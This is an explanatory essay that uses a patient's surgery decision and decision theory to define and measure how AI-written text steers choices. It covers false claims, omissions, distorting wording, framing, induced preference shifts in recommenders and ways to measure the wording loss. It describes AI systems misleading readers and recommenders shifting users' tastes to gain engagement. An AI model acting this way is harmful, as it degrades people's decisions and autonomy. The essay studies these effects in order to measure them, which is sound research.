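# Defining and Measuring Manipulative Steering by AI-Generated Text

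## How a text can change a choice

Reading a text before making a decision can change what a person decides. This effect is called steering, and both good and bad advice can have it. For example, a warning that stops someone from mixing two medicines steers them. Steering is manipulative only if it meets some further condition, and scholars disagree about what that condition is. The disagreement now matters in practice because large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, write some of the text that people read before medical and other serious decisions. Such a text can influence a reader through its facts or its phrasing, often in the same sentence, and anyone measuring manipulation has to distinguish the two effects. Philosophers have proposed definitions of manipulation, and decision theory, the study of how beliefs and desires should combine in a choice, offers a way to quantify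 them.

### The patient's decision

A decision problem consists of the options a person has, the facts they are unsure of, and how good each outcome is for them. For example, suppose a surgeon offers a patient an operation. If it works she gains 10, if it fails she loses 20, and if she declines she stays as she is, which she counts as 0. She thinks the operation is 60% likely to work. That figure is her degree of belief, which can change without any change in her body. The AI assistant she consults has a scan result that she has not seen. If the result is favourable, the chance of success is 80%; if it is unfavourable, the chance is 40%. The two results are equally likely, so 60% is a sensible belief for someone who doesn't know the result.

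Nobody can directly observe numbers like the 10 and the −20 in a patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the usual method for assigning them, which goes back to Frank Ramsey, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The method is to offer them a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and find the odds at which they like the lottery exactly as much as a certain trip to Bangkok. If they need a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, Bangkok is three-quarters of the way up their scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The patient's middle outcome is declining the operation. She finds that exactly as attractive as an operation with a two-thirds chance of success, so declining has a value of 0, which is two-thirds of the way from −20 to 10.

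These numbers, called utilities, measure value by the patient's own standards and contain no more information than her preferences do. Doubling them all would represent the same preferences. A loss of 4 to her may therefore not be as bad as a loss of 4 to somebody else, so averaging over many readers requires an extra assumption about how to compare different people's losses.

The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If *p* is the chance that the operation works, accepting has an expected utility of

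10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 20,

and declining has 0. Orthodox decision theory recommends the option with the higher figure, so she should accept only when *p* is above two-thirds.

| Chance of success | Expected utility of accepting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (unfavourable scan) | −8 | decline |
| 60% (scan unknown) | −2 | decline |
| 80% (favourable scan) | +4 | accept |

Medicine has a similar cut-off. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates Pauker and Kassirer's classic rule that a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who does not. A benefit of 10 and a harm of 20 again give two-thirds, although this is the probability of having a disease, while the probability in the patient's example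 is of an operation working. The paper also adds a term for how heavily a particular patient weighs harm against benefit, so two patients with the same prognosis can choose differently without either making a mistake.

### What the scan is worth to her

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. Among a hundred patients like her, the operation would work for 60 and fail for 40. The scan is favourable for 40 of the 60 patients the operation would help and for 10 of the 40 it would not. A favourable scan is therefore 8/3 times as common in the first group (40/60 against 10/40). Bayes' rule multiplies her initial odds by this ratio, so a favourable scan raises them from 1.5 (60 to 40) to 4, which is a probability of 80%. An unfavourable scan has a ratio of 4/9 and lowers the probability to 40%.

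The value of information is how much better a person can expect to do by deciding with it than without it. Without the scan, the patient declines and gets 0. With it, she has an even chance of learning that she should accept, worth 4 to her, and an even chance of learning that she should decline, worth 0, so the scan is worth 2 on average. All of that value comes from the case where the result changes her mind. If the possible results had been 65% and 55%, she would have declined either way and the scan would have been worth nothing. Pauker and Kassirer applied the same reasoning to diagnostic tests in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They derived a lower probability below which a doctor should withhold treatment and an upper one above which the doctor should treat at once. The test is worth doing only when the probability falls between the two.

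### Six routes from text to choice

The most welcome way for a text to change a choice is to give the reader a new fact. The assistant's answer includes the favourable scan, the patient's belief rises to 80%, and she accepts an operation she would otherwise have turned down.

A false claim can have the same effect on her belief but the opposite result. If the scan is unfavourable and the answer describes it as favourable, she accepts when the true chance is 40% and faces an expected loss of 8, whether the claim was a lie or a mistake.

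Omission can change a choice without any false statement. An answer that doesn't mention a favourable scan leaves her at 60%, and she declines. Omission has a stronger effect when the text also includes true statements. In *Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes a seller who stresses that a house has needed no repairs for ten years, even though it will clearly need many in the next six months. The buyer ends up with a false belief although the seller has not lied.

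Wording can also distort a belief when the reader has every relevant fact. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, describe this with a formula from the economist David Grether. In terms of odds, it is

new odds = (strength of evidence)^β × (old odds)^α,

where the strength of evidence is the ratio from Bayes' rule. With α and β both equal to 1 the formula is Bayes' rule itself. A β below 1 means that the reader under-reacts to the evidence, and an α below 1 that the reader neglects what they knew before. Suppose the assistant wraps the favourable scan in so many qualifications that the patient's β falls to 0.2. Her belief then creeps from 60% to about 65%, short of the threshold, and she declines.

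A text can also change how the outcomes feel to the patient while her belief stays accurate. Cheng and colleagues draw on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people actually choose. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. The patient's −20 for failure already includes how bad she considers it. If a text dwells on failed operations until failure feels more than twice that bad, she will decline the operation even at an 80% chance of success.

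Cheng and colleagues found possible signs of both kinds of distortion when they asked people with medical training to answer exam questions, read a model's analysis and reconsider. One participant gave up a correct answer about cervical cancer after focusing on the words "disruption of normal cell cycle regulation". Another gave up a correct answer about earwax after the analysis raised the possibility of undiagnosed hearing loss in a patient who reported hearing well. Participants wrote these explanations after seeing the right answers, so the explanations are weak evidence of why they changed their minds. The earwax analysis also contained a factual suggestion, which may have influenced the participant as much as the emphasis did.

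Framing, which means presenting the same facts in a way that changes how people weigh them, is the best-known example of how wording can change a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), by the philosopher Robert Noggle, cites evidence that patients choose an operation more often when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of a 10% fatality rate. Those two figures are logically equivalent. "70% of patients improve" and "30% of patients experience adverse effects" are not, although Cheng and colleagues offer them as two descriptions of identical data. A patient can improve and suffer adverse effects, or do neither, so switching between the two statements changes the facts as well as the frame. Some defenders of deliberate framing point out that a doctor has to state the figure one way or the other. Noggle answers that a passenger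 on a crowded subway train cannot avoid jostling people, but that does not excuse him if he uses the crush to bump a rival for a job out of the door.

The last way a text can change her choice is by changing what she wants. Suppose the assistant convinces her that an active life matters more than she had thought, so that a successful operation is now worth 20 to her. Her threshold for accepting drops to one half, and she accepts at a 60% chance of success without having learned anything about her chances. Accepting is worth +4 by her new values and −2 by her old ones. Expected utility theory cannot determine which values should count, because it does not address which desires are appropriate.

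### Persuasion, coercion, deception and manipulation

Ordinary language sorts influences by how they work. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines rational persuasion as offering someone reasons they can think about and evaluate, and coercion as constraining someone's options until the only rational course is the one the coercer intends. The target of either usually knows what is going on. Deception, in the standard definition Sunstein gives, means intentionally causing false beliefs, with or without a false statement. A lie is narrower, since it requires a statement that the speaker does not believe. Manipulation is harder to define, because most writers distinguish it from both rational persuasion and coercion, but so is plenty of innocent behaviour, such as dressing up for a job interview.

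Noggle groups the main attempts at a definition by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Subliminal advertising would bypass reason if it worked the way people imagine. Taken literally, though, a definition based on bypassing reason excludes guilt trips and most other everyday tactics, because their targets still deliberate. A looser version counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, including frightening pictures of what smoking does to the body, which few people consider manipulative.

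Susser and colleagues avoid both difficulties by making concealment the test. In their view, to manipulate someone is to influence their decisions intentionally and covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Unhidden influence, such as an open guilt trip, is a problem for this definition. They reply that the manipulator in such cases was usually trying to be covert and failed. That may be true of many guilt trips, but it is hard to believe of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone and has never concealed why.

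On the trickery view, a manipulator leads someone into a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, misplaced attention or an emotion that does not suit the situation. Iago induces all three in Othello. The definition fits several of the routes above well, including wording that leads people to give failure too much weight. It has trouble with emotional blackmail, because someone who hears that a friend will sulk unless they give in may correctly believe this and give in for that reason. Supporters of the view also disagree about whether the mental state must actually be faulty, or whether the manipulator only has to think it is.

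Some writers define manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, which covers emotional blackmail. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient agrees in order to preserve their relationship. The definition does not cover pure misdirection, such as Iago's, which puts no pressure on anyone. Most writers on pressure accept this and claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation. Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers more cases but does not explain what the two have in common. Noggle proposes that both induce a mistake, and that people who yield to pressure act against their better judgement. In a 2025 book, Shlomo Cohen denies that manipulation has any set of necessary and sufficient conditions.

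### The appeal of a number

Manipulation can be measured before philosophers agree on how to define it. Anne Barnhill, a participant in that debate, has suggested that for many practical purposes, defining manipulation matters less than identifying the feature of an influence that prompts the complaint. A common complaint is that the person chose worse than they would otherwise have chosen, and decision theory can measure how much worse. It also specifies which reasons matter, which is a difficulty for accounts on which manipulation makes people respond badly to reasons. The relevant reasons are the patient's own utilities and the probabilities that the available information supports. Cheng and colleagues take this approach to a problem with the same structure as the patient's, a choice between a safe default and a risky treatment. They use the term "rhetorical misalignment" for cases where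 a reader's expected utility is lower under a model's wording than under rational use of the same information. The difference is the wording loss.

A quantity also makes it possible to rank mistakes by how much the patient loses. If wording leads her to decline when her true chance is 80%, she loses 4. If it leads her to accept when her true chance is 40%, she loses 8. Accepting at 65% would also be a mistake, but she would lose only 0.5.

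Such a definition leaves out some of what people mean by manipulation. Suppose the surgeon's displeasure would make declining worse for the patient by 3. At 60%, declining is now worth −3 and accepting −2, so she rightly accepts. Her loss is zero when measured against the best choice open to her under pressure, yet this is exactly the kind of pressure Faden, Beauchamp and King had in mind. This measure of loss also leaves out damage to autonomy, a person's capacity to direct their own life, which Susser and colleagues regard as the deeper harm. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to them, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, and that researchers would have to show a loss of autonomy by experiment.

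Manipulation can also benefit its target. In one of Noggle's cases, a man manipulates a friend to keep her from going back to an abusive partner she had resolved to leave. Many people would still think it better if he had found another way. Sunstein takes such cases as a reason to define manipulation before judging it, since a doctor might manipulate a patient to protect her health. If a text frightens the patient out of an operation that has a 40% chance of success, she has made the choice that serves her best, so her loss is zero regardless of how the text influenced her.

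## Establishing what the person would have chosen otherwise

We can say that a text changed someone's choice only by comparing that choice with one the person would have made in different circumstances. Researchers can choose from at least five such comparisons, and the same text can look harmful against one and harmless against another. All five hold the patient's goals fixed, whatever she reads. Whether to idealise her goals as well is a separate question.

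### Five comparison choices

The simplest comparison is with the answer a person gave before reading the AI's text. It needs no second group, and it shows which individuals changed their minds. In Cheng and colleagues' study of medical exam questions, participants changed their answer in 37.8% of trials after reading analyses by GPT-5.1. They went from a wrong answer to the right one in 25.6% of trials, from the right answer to a wrong one in 2.4%, and from one wrong answer to another in 9.8%. Treating every change as manipulation would therefore mostly count useful corrections. Cheng and colleagues could identify the harmful changes, from a correct to an incorrect answer, only because the exam had an answer key.

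Using a person's earlier answer as the baseline can also hide harm. A patient may intend to decline an operation before she consults the assistant. If the assistant then buries a favourable scan in qualifications and she still declines, comparing her two answers shows no effect, even though she has missed an operation she should have had.

People given a second chance at a question may also change their answer without any help, because they notice a detail they had missed or begin to doubt a good answer. In 19 cases, Cheng and colleagues' participants switched to a new wrong answer after receiving an analysis that gave the right one. The wording may have confused them, but some may have just had second thoughts. The procedure cannot separate these explanations because everyone who revised had an analysis to read.

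Researchers could separate the effect of the text from the effect of reconsidering by asking some participants, chosen at random, to reconsider without reading anything new. If 6% of patients switched after only reconsidering and 15% switched after reading the assistant's answer, the text raised switching by 9 percentage points. The comparison is a little artificial, because few people outside a study reconsider a decision on request. The request may also hint that the first answer was wrong, which would make the 6% higher than the share who would have changed their minds at home.

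Comparing readers with a randomised group that read nothing shows the overall effect of the text, including its facts, emphasis and omissions. Both groups experience the same outside events, and nobody has to commit to an answer beforehand. Like the earlier answer, though, this comparison does not distinguish a patient who learned something useful from one whom the text misled. It also measures only the average effect. If a text persuades 10 patients in a hundred to accept and frightens 10 others out of accepting, the same number accept in both groups, so the estimated effect is zero even though the text changed 20 decisions. Patients who don't get the assistant's answer may also ask the surgeon or search the web, in which case the study compares the assistant with those sources rather than with no information.

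Researchers can measure the effect of a text's wording by comparing the choices people make after reading it with those made after reading a neutral restatement, which is meant to keep every factual claim and remove the rhetoric. If the restatement succeeds, any difference in choices comes from the wording. This comparison cannot detect false claims or omissions, because the restatement has the same ones as the original.

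The informed choice is the one that best serves the person's own goals given all the relevant information the model had. Cheng and colleagues' standard of rational use is a choice of this kind, based on everything the AI knows about the case. Comparing the person's actual choice with the informed choice reveals the effects of falsehoods and omissions as well as distorting words, but it also picks up mistakes that have nothing to do with the text. A patient who under-reacts to every test result would decline even after a plain report of a favourable scan, and she would fall short of the informed choice by the same 4 as if the assistant had misled her.

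The table applies these comparisons to four texts the patient might read, assuming that she responds to plainly stated facts as Bayes' rule requires and that she would decline without the text. The second assumption means that her earlier answer, her second look and the choice of similar patients who read nothing all agree.

| What the text does | Her choice after reading | Without the text | After a neutral restatement | Informed choice |
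|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a favourable scan plainly | accept | decline | accept | accept |
| Buries a favourable scan in qualifications | decline | decline | accept | accept |
| Leaves out a favourable scan | decline | decline | decline | accept |
| Reports an unfavourable scan as favourable | accept | decline | accept | decline |

A researcher who compared the person's choice only with what she would have chosen without the text would flag the honest report as manipulative and miss both the text that buried the scan and the one that omitted it. Comparing her choice with the one she would have made if informed distinguishes the honest report from the other three texts, but doesn't show what was wrong with them. For that, the researcher also needs to know what the person would have chosen after reading a neutral restatement of the text, because that choice differs from her actual one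 only where the wording was at fault.

### Change that would have happened anyway

We can reasonably treat the patient's goals as fixed while she reads one answer, but someone who consults an assistant every day for a year will change during that year anyway. The patient may talk to other patients, get used to her symptoms, or come to care more about an active life. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue that a person's initial state is a poor comparison because people change even when nobody manipulates them, and because many changes are good for them, as when a news service keeps a reader informed.

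Suppose the share of patients who would accept an operation rises from 40% to 60% over a year of using the assistant. Measured against their earlier answers, the assistant's effect is 20 percentage points. But if the share rose from 40% to 55% in a randomised group without the assistant, 15 of those points would have occurred anyway, so the effect is 5 points. Earlier answers can also understate the effect. If the share in the group without the assistant had fallen to 30%, the effect would be 30 points.

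The fullest attempt to build natural change into a measure concerns recommender systems, the software that selects which posts or videos to show a user. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) set out to measure how far a recommender moves people's tastes away from where they would have gone on their own. Ideally, the comparison would be with a user who could see and take in all the available content. Since no such user exists, they use one whose recommender picks items at random, and they call the resulting changes natural preference shifts. A random feed still reflects the catalogue, so people will see a lot of football if most of the catalogue is about football, but nobody is selecting items in order to change them.

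The measure takes the items a user picked from the real recommender and values them twice, by the tastes the user ended up with and by the tastes the user would have had. If *x* is the item picked at a given moment, *u* the user's tastes under the real recommender and *v* their tastes under the random one, the distance is

*D* = the expected sum over time of (value of *x* by *u* − value of *x* by *v*).

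A user who has come to love videos that their undisturbed self would have found worthless gets a high *D*.

Researchers can't directly observe a real person's tastes, so Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users, whose tastes they could observe. One recommender maximised immediate engagement, and another maximised engagement over the long run, which rewarded it for moving users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy. They trained a third to satisfy users' current, initial and natural tastes at once. The figures below are total engagement, averaged over 1,000 simulated users.

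| Recommender | Valued by tastes at the time | By initial tastes | By natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| All three measures | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender is the best of the three by ordinary engagement figures, but its items had negative value when judged by the tastes users would otherwise have had. *D* for this recommender is 8.58 (7.49 minus −1.09), while the same calculation with initial tastes gives 7.57. Using initial tastes understates the recommender's influence because users given the random feed drifted in the opposite direction from where the recommender pushed them.

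These results show that the measure can detect such a shift. They don't show how often real recommenders cause one, because Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which shifting users' tastes would benefit the recommender, and took their rule for how tastes change from an economic model. Carroll and colleagues also accept that the measure will flag some harmless shifts, because people can change for the better in ways a random feed would never cause. Natural change is not always good for people either, since a patient without an assistant might spend the year reading rumours.

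### Informed choices without an answer key

The right option for the patient depends on her own utilities as well as on the scan, so her decision can't be checked against a single correct answer. Political scientists have the same difficulty with voters, who can make mistakes even though no candidate is right for everybody. In *Voting Correctly*, Lau and Redlawsk (1997) judged voters by their "fully informed interests", counting a vote as correct if the voter would have chosen the same candidate with full information about the candidates.

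One way to find out which candidate a voter would have chosen with full information is to provide the information and ask again. Lau and Redlawsk ran a mock presidential primary in which people voted on incomplete information. They then gave each voter all the available information about two of the candidates and asked whether the voter would keep the original vote. About two-thirds would, according to Lau, Andersen and Redlawsk in *An Exploration of Correct Voting in Recent U.S. Presidential Elections*. This test is attractive because voters decide for themselves whether they made a mistake, but it assumes that they read the full information and use it well. Some may instead defend the vote they already cast, which would make the two-thirds figure too high.

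The test takes a lot of experimental time, so Lau and Redlawsk also devised a version that works with ordinary survey data. The survey records what voters want and which issues they consider important, and experts judge where the candidates stand. The correct vote is for the candidate who fits the voter best. By this measure, about 75% of voters chose correctly in the five US presidential elections from 1972 to 1988. The patient's informed choice can be worked out in the same way, taking the values from her own utilities and the facts from experts, who judge what probability the scan supports.

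In the experiments, the two methods agreed for just over 74% of voters, which suggests that they measure something in common. But they disagreed about roughly a quarter of voters, and the survey method classes about the same share of real votes as mistakes. The survey method is therefore safer for comparing groups than for judging whether a particular voter made a mistake. As expected, correct voting was more common when only two candidates were serious contenders, when their positions were further apart, and when campaign resources were more evenly divided.

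*Uninformed votes* (Bartels, 1996) estimates how people would have voted if they had been well informed, using a method that requires neither new information nor expert placements. Larry Bartels used surveys taken after six presidential elections to estimate how votes vary with political knowledge among people with similar social and demographic characteristics. He then assigned everyone a hypothetical informed vote. For example, a retired nurse who knows little about politics is assigned the model's predicted probability of voting Democratic for a well-informed retired nurse who otherwise resembles her.

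The real and hypothetical probabilities differed by about ten percentage points on average. Some of these differences cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates did almost two points better. In *How smart is the American voter?*, Bartels later described actual votes as about halfway between fully informed choices and coin flips.

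This method compares different people rather than tracking how anyone's choices change as they learn. It relies on the strong assumption that people who know more differ from demographically similar people only in what they know. People who follow politics closely may also differ in temperament and values from others of the same age, income and religion. If they do, the model's estimate of what the uninformed nurse would choose if informed reflects other people's goals as well as their knowledge. Estimating the patient's informed choice from what medically literate patients choose would carry the same risk.

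Experts' own purchases are a better guide when experts want the same thing as everyone else. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2014) studied products that are physically the same under a national brand and a store brand. The store brand may cost a third as much, according to *Informed Shoppers and Brand Premiums* (2014), the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study. The study found that the average consumer chose the national brand of headache remedy 26% of the time and pharmacists only 9%. If pharmacists want the same things from a headache pill as other people, and differ only in knowing what is in it, about 17 in every 100 purchases are mistakes.

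For pantry staples such as salt and sugar, national brands' share of purchases was 12 percentage points lower among chefs than among similar people who were not chefs. When Bronnenberg and colleagues extended the analysis to 50 health categories and 241 food and drink categories, mistakes explained a sizeable share of the extra people pay for branded health products, but a much smaller share for most food and drink. Experts' choices are a less suitable guide for the patient's operation than for aspirin, because a surgeon who would refuse the same operation might be well informed, or might simply be more afraid than the patient of an outcome that would end a surgeon's career.

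### People who choose the same way under both wordings

Economists have also tried to infer what people want from choices that wording may have distorted, without relying on experts or a model of informed voters. Bernheim and Rangel (2009) proposed inferring a person's preferences only from choices that stay the same when the frame changes. Goldin and Reck (2018) point out in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* that researchers usually see each person choose under only one frame, so they cannot tell whose choices would have stayed the same. Showing people both frames does not fully solve this, because the order can itself affect the choice. Even with perfect data, the method cannot identify the preferences of people whose choices change with the frame.

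The method Goldin and Reck published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020 does not require observing anyone twice. Suppose many patients have the same favourable scan but different utilities. Researchers randomly give each patient one of two texts with identical facts, one favouring the operation and the other favouring declining it. Of the patients who read the text favouring the operation, 80% accept, compared with 50% of those who read the other.

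Suppose also that neither text pushes anyone in the opposite direction from the one it favours, an assumption called frame monotonicity. Then a patient who accepts even after the text that favours declining would accept after either, so 50% of patients always accept. By the same reasoning, the 20% who decline even after the text that favours the operation always decline. The texts sway the remaining 30%. Random assignment makes this subtraction legitimate, because the patients who read one text are then a fair sample of all of them. Among the 70% who choose consistently,

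50 / (50 + 20) ≈ 71%

prefer the operation.

These figures don't show what the 30% of patients swayed by the texts prefer. Each of them accepts the operation after one text and declines it after the other, so the data would be the same whether all of them wanted it or none did. The share of all patients who prefer the operation could therefore be anywhere from 50% to 80%. This is a problem for a measure of steering, because the method cannot recover the preferences of the people whom the wording affected.

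The swayed patients may not resemble the consistent ones, so we can't assume that 71% of them prefer the operation too. Goldin and Reck tested this kind of assumption on a large American firm that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan by default in 1998. Before the change 49.1% joined, and after it 85.9% did, so about 63% were consistent, and 77.7% of those preferred to be in the plan. But in groups of employees where more people were consistent, a larger share of the consistent ones tended to favour joining, which suggests that preferences and consistency are related. When Goldin and Reck matched the swayed employees to consistent ones of the same pay, age, sex and race, they estimated that about 71% of the swayed wanted to join. When they assumed instead that people stick with the default because little is at stake for them, the estimate was 56%.

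The assumption about direction also matters, because some readers dislike being pushed and do the opposite. In the most extreme case that fits the patients' figures, 30% always accept, 50% follow whichever text they read and 20% defy it. Acceptance is still 80% after one text (30 + 50) and 50% after the other (30 + 20). In that case, only 30% of patients certainly prefer the operation and as many as 70% might prefer to decline, even though at least half of patients accept under either text. Researchers can rule out some patterns of defiance by checking subgroups. At the pension firm, enrolment by default raised participation in every group that Goldin and Reck examined, which is consistent with frame monotonicity but doesn't prove it.

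The method assumes that a consistent choice, one the person would make after reading either text, is the one that serves them best. This assumption can fail when both texts leave out the same important information. If neither mentions a serious complication, for example, patients who would accept the treatment after reading either one may all be making the same mistake.

The two wordings must also not change what patients have reason to want. Goldin and Reck consider whether employees took the pension default as advice from their employer, but doubt it because employees who had joined under the old rules did not move their contributions to the new default rate. This possibility is harder to dismiss for an AI assistant, because patients consult it for advice and may reasonably take a favourable tone as its recommendation. The tone would then be evidence as well as a frame.

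Researchers can learn what some of the swayed patients prefer by making them harder to sway. Goldin and Reck suggest varying something, such as time pressure, that affects how easily the frame sways people but not what they want. Suppose that when patients have longer to decide, 65% accept after the text that favours the operation and 55% after the other. By the earlier subtraction, 55% now always accept and 35% always decline. Extra time has therefore made another 20% of patients consistent, and only a quarter of them (5 in 20) prefer the operation, compared with 71% of the originally consistent patients. The share of all patients who prefer the operation, previously known to be between 50% and 80%, is now known to be between 55% and 65%, provided that the extra time made nobody easier to sway and changed nobody's goals. The remaining 10% follow the text even with more time, so their preferences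 are still unknown.

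## Calculating what the wording costs the reader

Cheng and colleagues compare three average payoffs for the same decision to measure, on one scale, how much a patient loses by departing from her informed choice and how much she stood to gain from the assistant in the first place. We can't work out either amount just from knowing that the two choices differ. The comparison uses averages because the same style of writing can be harmless after one scan result and harmful after another.

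### Three payoffs

R₀, the payoff without the model's information, is what a rational person gets by relying on what they already know. The patient would decline, so R₀ is 0.

R∗ is the average payoff of someone who has all the model's information and uses it rationally. For the patient it is 2, the average of the 4 she gets by accepting after a favourable scan and the 0 she gets by declining after an unfavourable one.

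Rₗ is the actual reader's average payoff. The l stands for the model's language, which Cheng and colleagues treat as a rule that determines what the model would write for each thing it might know. A single text is therefore not enough to calculate Rₗ. We also need to know what the assistant would have written if the scan had shown the opposite result, and how the patient would have responded.

If *x* is the scan result and E means an average weighted by probability, the three payoffs are

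R₀ = the highest E[payoff] that any one option gives,

R∗ = E[the highest expected payoff that any option gives, once *x* is known],

Rₗ = E[the payoff of the option she picks after reading the text written for *x*].

The differences between them have names:

- the value of the information is R∗ − R₀
- the realised value is Rₗ − R₀
- the wording loss is R∗ − Rₗ

Cheng and colleagues define rhetorical misalignment as a wording loss above zero. The realised value plus the wording loss always equals the value of the information.

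Suppose the assistant reports the scan accurately, but in such an upbeat way that the patient accepts regardless of what the scan shows. Half the time she gains 4 and half the time she loses 8, so Rₗ is −2. The wording loss of 4 outweighs the 2 that the information was worth, so she would have done better not to consult the assistant.

With two scan results and two options, there are only four ways she can respond.

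| Effect of the wording | After a favourable scan | After an unfavourable scan | Rₗ | Realised value | Wording loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | accept | decline | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Gloomy | decline | decline | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Upbeat | accept | accept | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| Confusing, so she takes each result for the other | decline | accept | −4 | −4 | 6 |

Gloomy wording makes the information useless to her but leaves her no worse off than if she had read nothing, because she was going to decline anyway. Each wording leads to a mistake after only one of the two results, but upbeat wording leads to twice the loss, because she loses 8 by accepting at 40% and only 4 by declining at 80%.

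### Why information cannot hurt a rational reader

R∗ can't fall below R₀, because a rational person who receives information is free to ignore it. The patient could decline whichever result she gets and be sure of 0. Choosing the best option after each result must do at least as well as that, and it does better whenever some result would change her mind. This guarantee depends on her knowing what each result means. Someone who wrongly believed a favourable scan implied a 30% chance of success could lose by acting on that belief.

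Real readers lack this protection. The patient could avoid the harm by ignoring the upbeat text, but she doesn't know that its tone is distorting her judgement, so Rₗ can fall below R₀.

Rₗ normally can't exceed R∗ either, because nobody can beat the best available choice using the same information. The exception is when the reader knows something the model doesn't. Suppose the patient once reacted badly to an anaesthetic and didn't mention it. She may be right to decline after a favourable scan, yet the calculation would record a loss of 4. To check for this, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose testing whether a rational agent would choose better if it knew people's decisions as well as the model's information. If it would, people must know something the model doesn't, and the benchmark should include it.

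R∗ is also the same for every wording, although good wording can bring an actual reader closer to it. In a related result, Guo and colleagues prove that when software generates an explanation of a model's prediction from that prediction and the details of the case, the explanation can't improve the choices of a rational agent who already has both. The same reasoning applies to words that a model chooses based on the information it has.

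### Distorted beliefs and distorted values

Upbeat wording could lead the patient to accept after an unfavourable scan by changing what she believes. If the true 40% feels like 70%, accepting seems to be worth

10 × 0.7 − 20 × 0.3 = +1.

It could also change how bad failure feels while her belief stays at 40%. If a loss of 20 feels like a loss of 5, accepting seems to be worth

10 × 0.4 − 5 × 0.6 = +1.

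She accepts in both cases, and her true expected payoff is −8. The wording loss can't distinguish the cases, but asking her how likely the operation is to work would distinguish them. The calculation also scores her choice by her original utilities, so it treats the smaller felt loss as an error, although some people might regard that smaller loss as a new preference.

Grether's formula, which Cheng and colleagues use to model distorted beliefs, multiplies the strength of the evidence, raised to the power β, by the old odds, raised to the power α. A β above 1 means that the reader over-reacts to evidence, and an α above 1 that they rely too heavily on what they believed before. An unfavourable scan has an evidence ratio of 4/9, and the patient's old odds are 1.5. If she merely under-reacts to the bad news, her belief ends up somewhere between 40% and 60%, which is still below her threshold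 of two-thirds. For her to accept, the wording must also strengthen her earlier optimism. With β at ½ and α at 3, her new odds are

(4/9)^½ × 1.5³ = 2.25,

which is a probability of 69%.

A β of 1 and an α of 4 also give odds of exactly 2.25, so one reported belief can't show whether she discounted the scan or only clung to her earlier view. Researchers would also need to know what she believes after a favourable scan, for which the first pair of values predicts 85% and the second 93%.

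For distorted values, Cheng and colleagues use the value function from prospect theory, where *x* is a gain or loss from the reference point:

v(*x*) = *x*^γ for gains,

v(*x*) = −λ(−*x*)^δ for losses.

The multiplier λ is above 1 because losses weigh more than equal gains, which is known as loss aversion. Exponents below 1 make each further unit of gain or loss matter less than the one before. The full theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, because people may treat a small chance as larger than it is even when they know the correct figure.

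Loss aversion can explain gloomy wording more easily than upbeat wording. With both exponents at 1, a loss of 20 would feel like 5 only if λ were ¼, but in prospect theory λ is greater than 1.

A change of reference point is a more plausible explanation. Suppose the text describes life after a successful operation as normal. Success is then 0, the patient's present condition is a loss of 10 and failure is a loss of 30. No outcome is a gain, so λ no longer affects the choice. If δ is 0.4, the loss of 30 feels only about 1.55 times as bad as the loss of 10, and she will accept the operation if its chance of success is above 36%. This calculation applies the value function to her utilities, whereas economists usually apply it to amounts of money, so it illustrates the mechanism rather than predicting what a patient would do.

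### Errors that cost nothing

A text can distort the patient's beliefs without causing any wording loss. If she over-reacts to a favourable scan with a β of 2, her odds become

(8/3)² × 1.5 ≈ 10.7,

and her belief rises to about 91% instead of 80%. She accepts, as she should. The same over-reaction to an unfavourable scan takes her belief down to about 23% instead of 40%, and she rightly declines. Rₗ is 2 and the wording loss is zero, although both of her beliefs are wrong.

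These errors would matter in a different decision. If failure had a payoff of −60 rather than −20, she should accept only when the chance of success is above 86%. She would accept because she believes the chance is 91%, but it is actually 80%, so her expected payoff would be −4. A wording loss of zero therefore shows only that the text did no harm in one decision. The patient may take the same inflated belief into her next one, such as whether to arrange help at home in case the operation fails.

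In *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of baseline and benchmark to evaluate charts. They point out that a yes-or-no choice reveals little about the belief behind it, and recommend asking people for their beliefs directly or offering them a finer range of options.

A researcher who asks people for their beliefs can score them with a proper scoring rule, which gives people the highest expected score when they report what they really believe. One such rule penalises the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Under this rule, believing 91% when the truth is 80% adds about 0.013 to the expected penalty, and believing 70% when the truth is 40% adds 0.09. The score now registers the first error, but it doesn't measure how much that error matters to the patient.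 Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest checking a whole range of payoffs when nobody knows which decision people will face.

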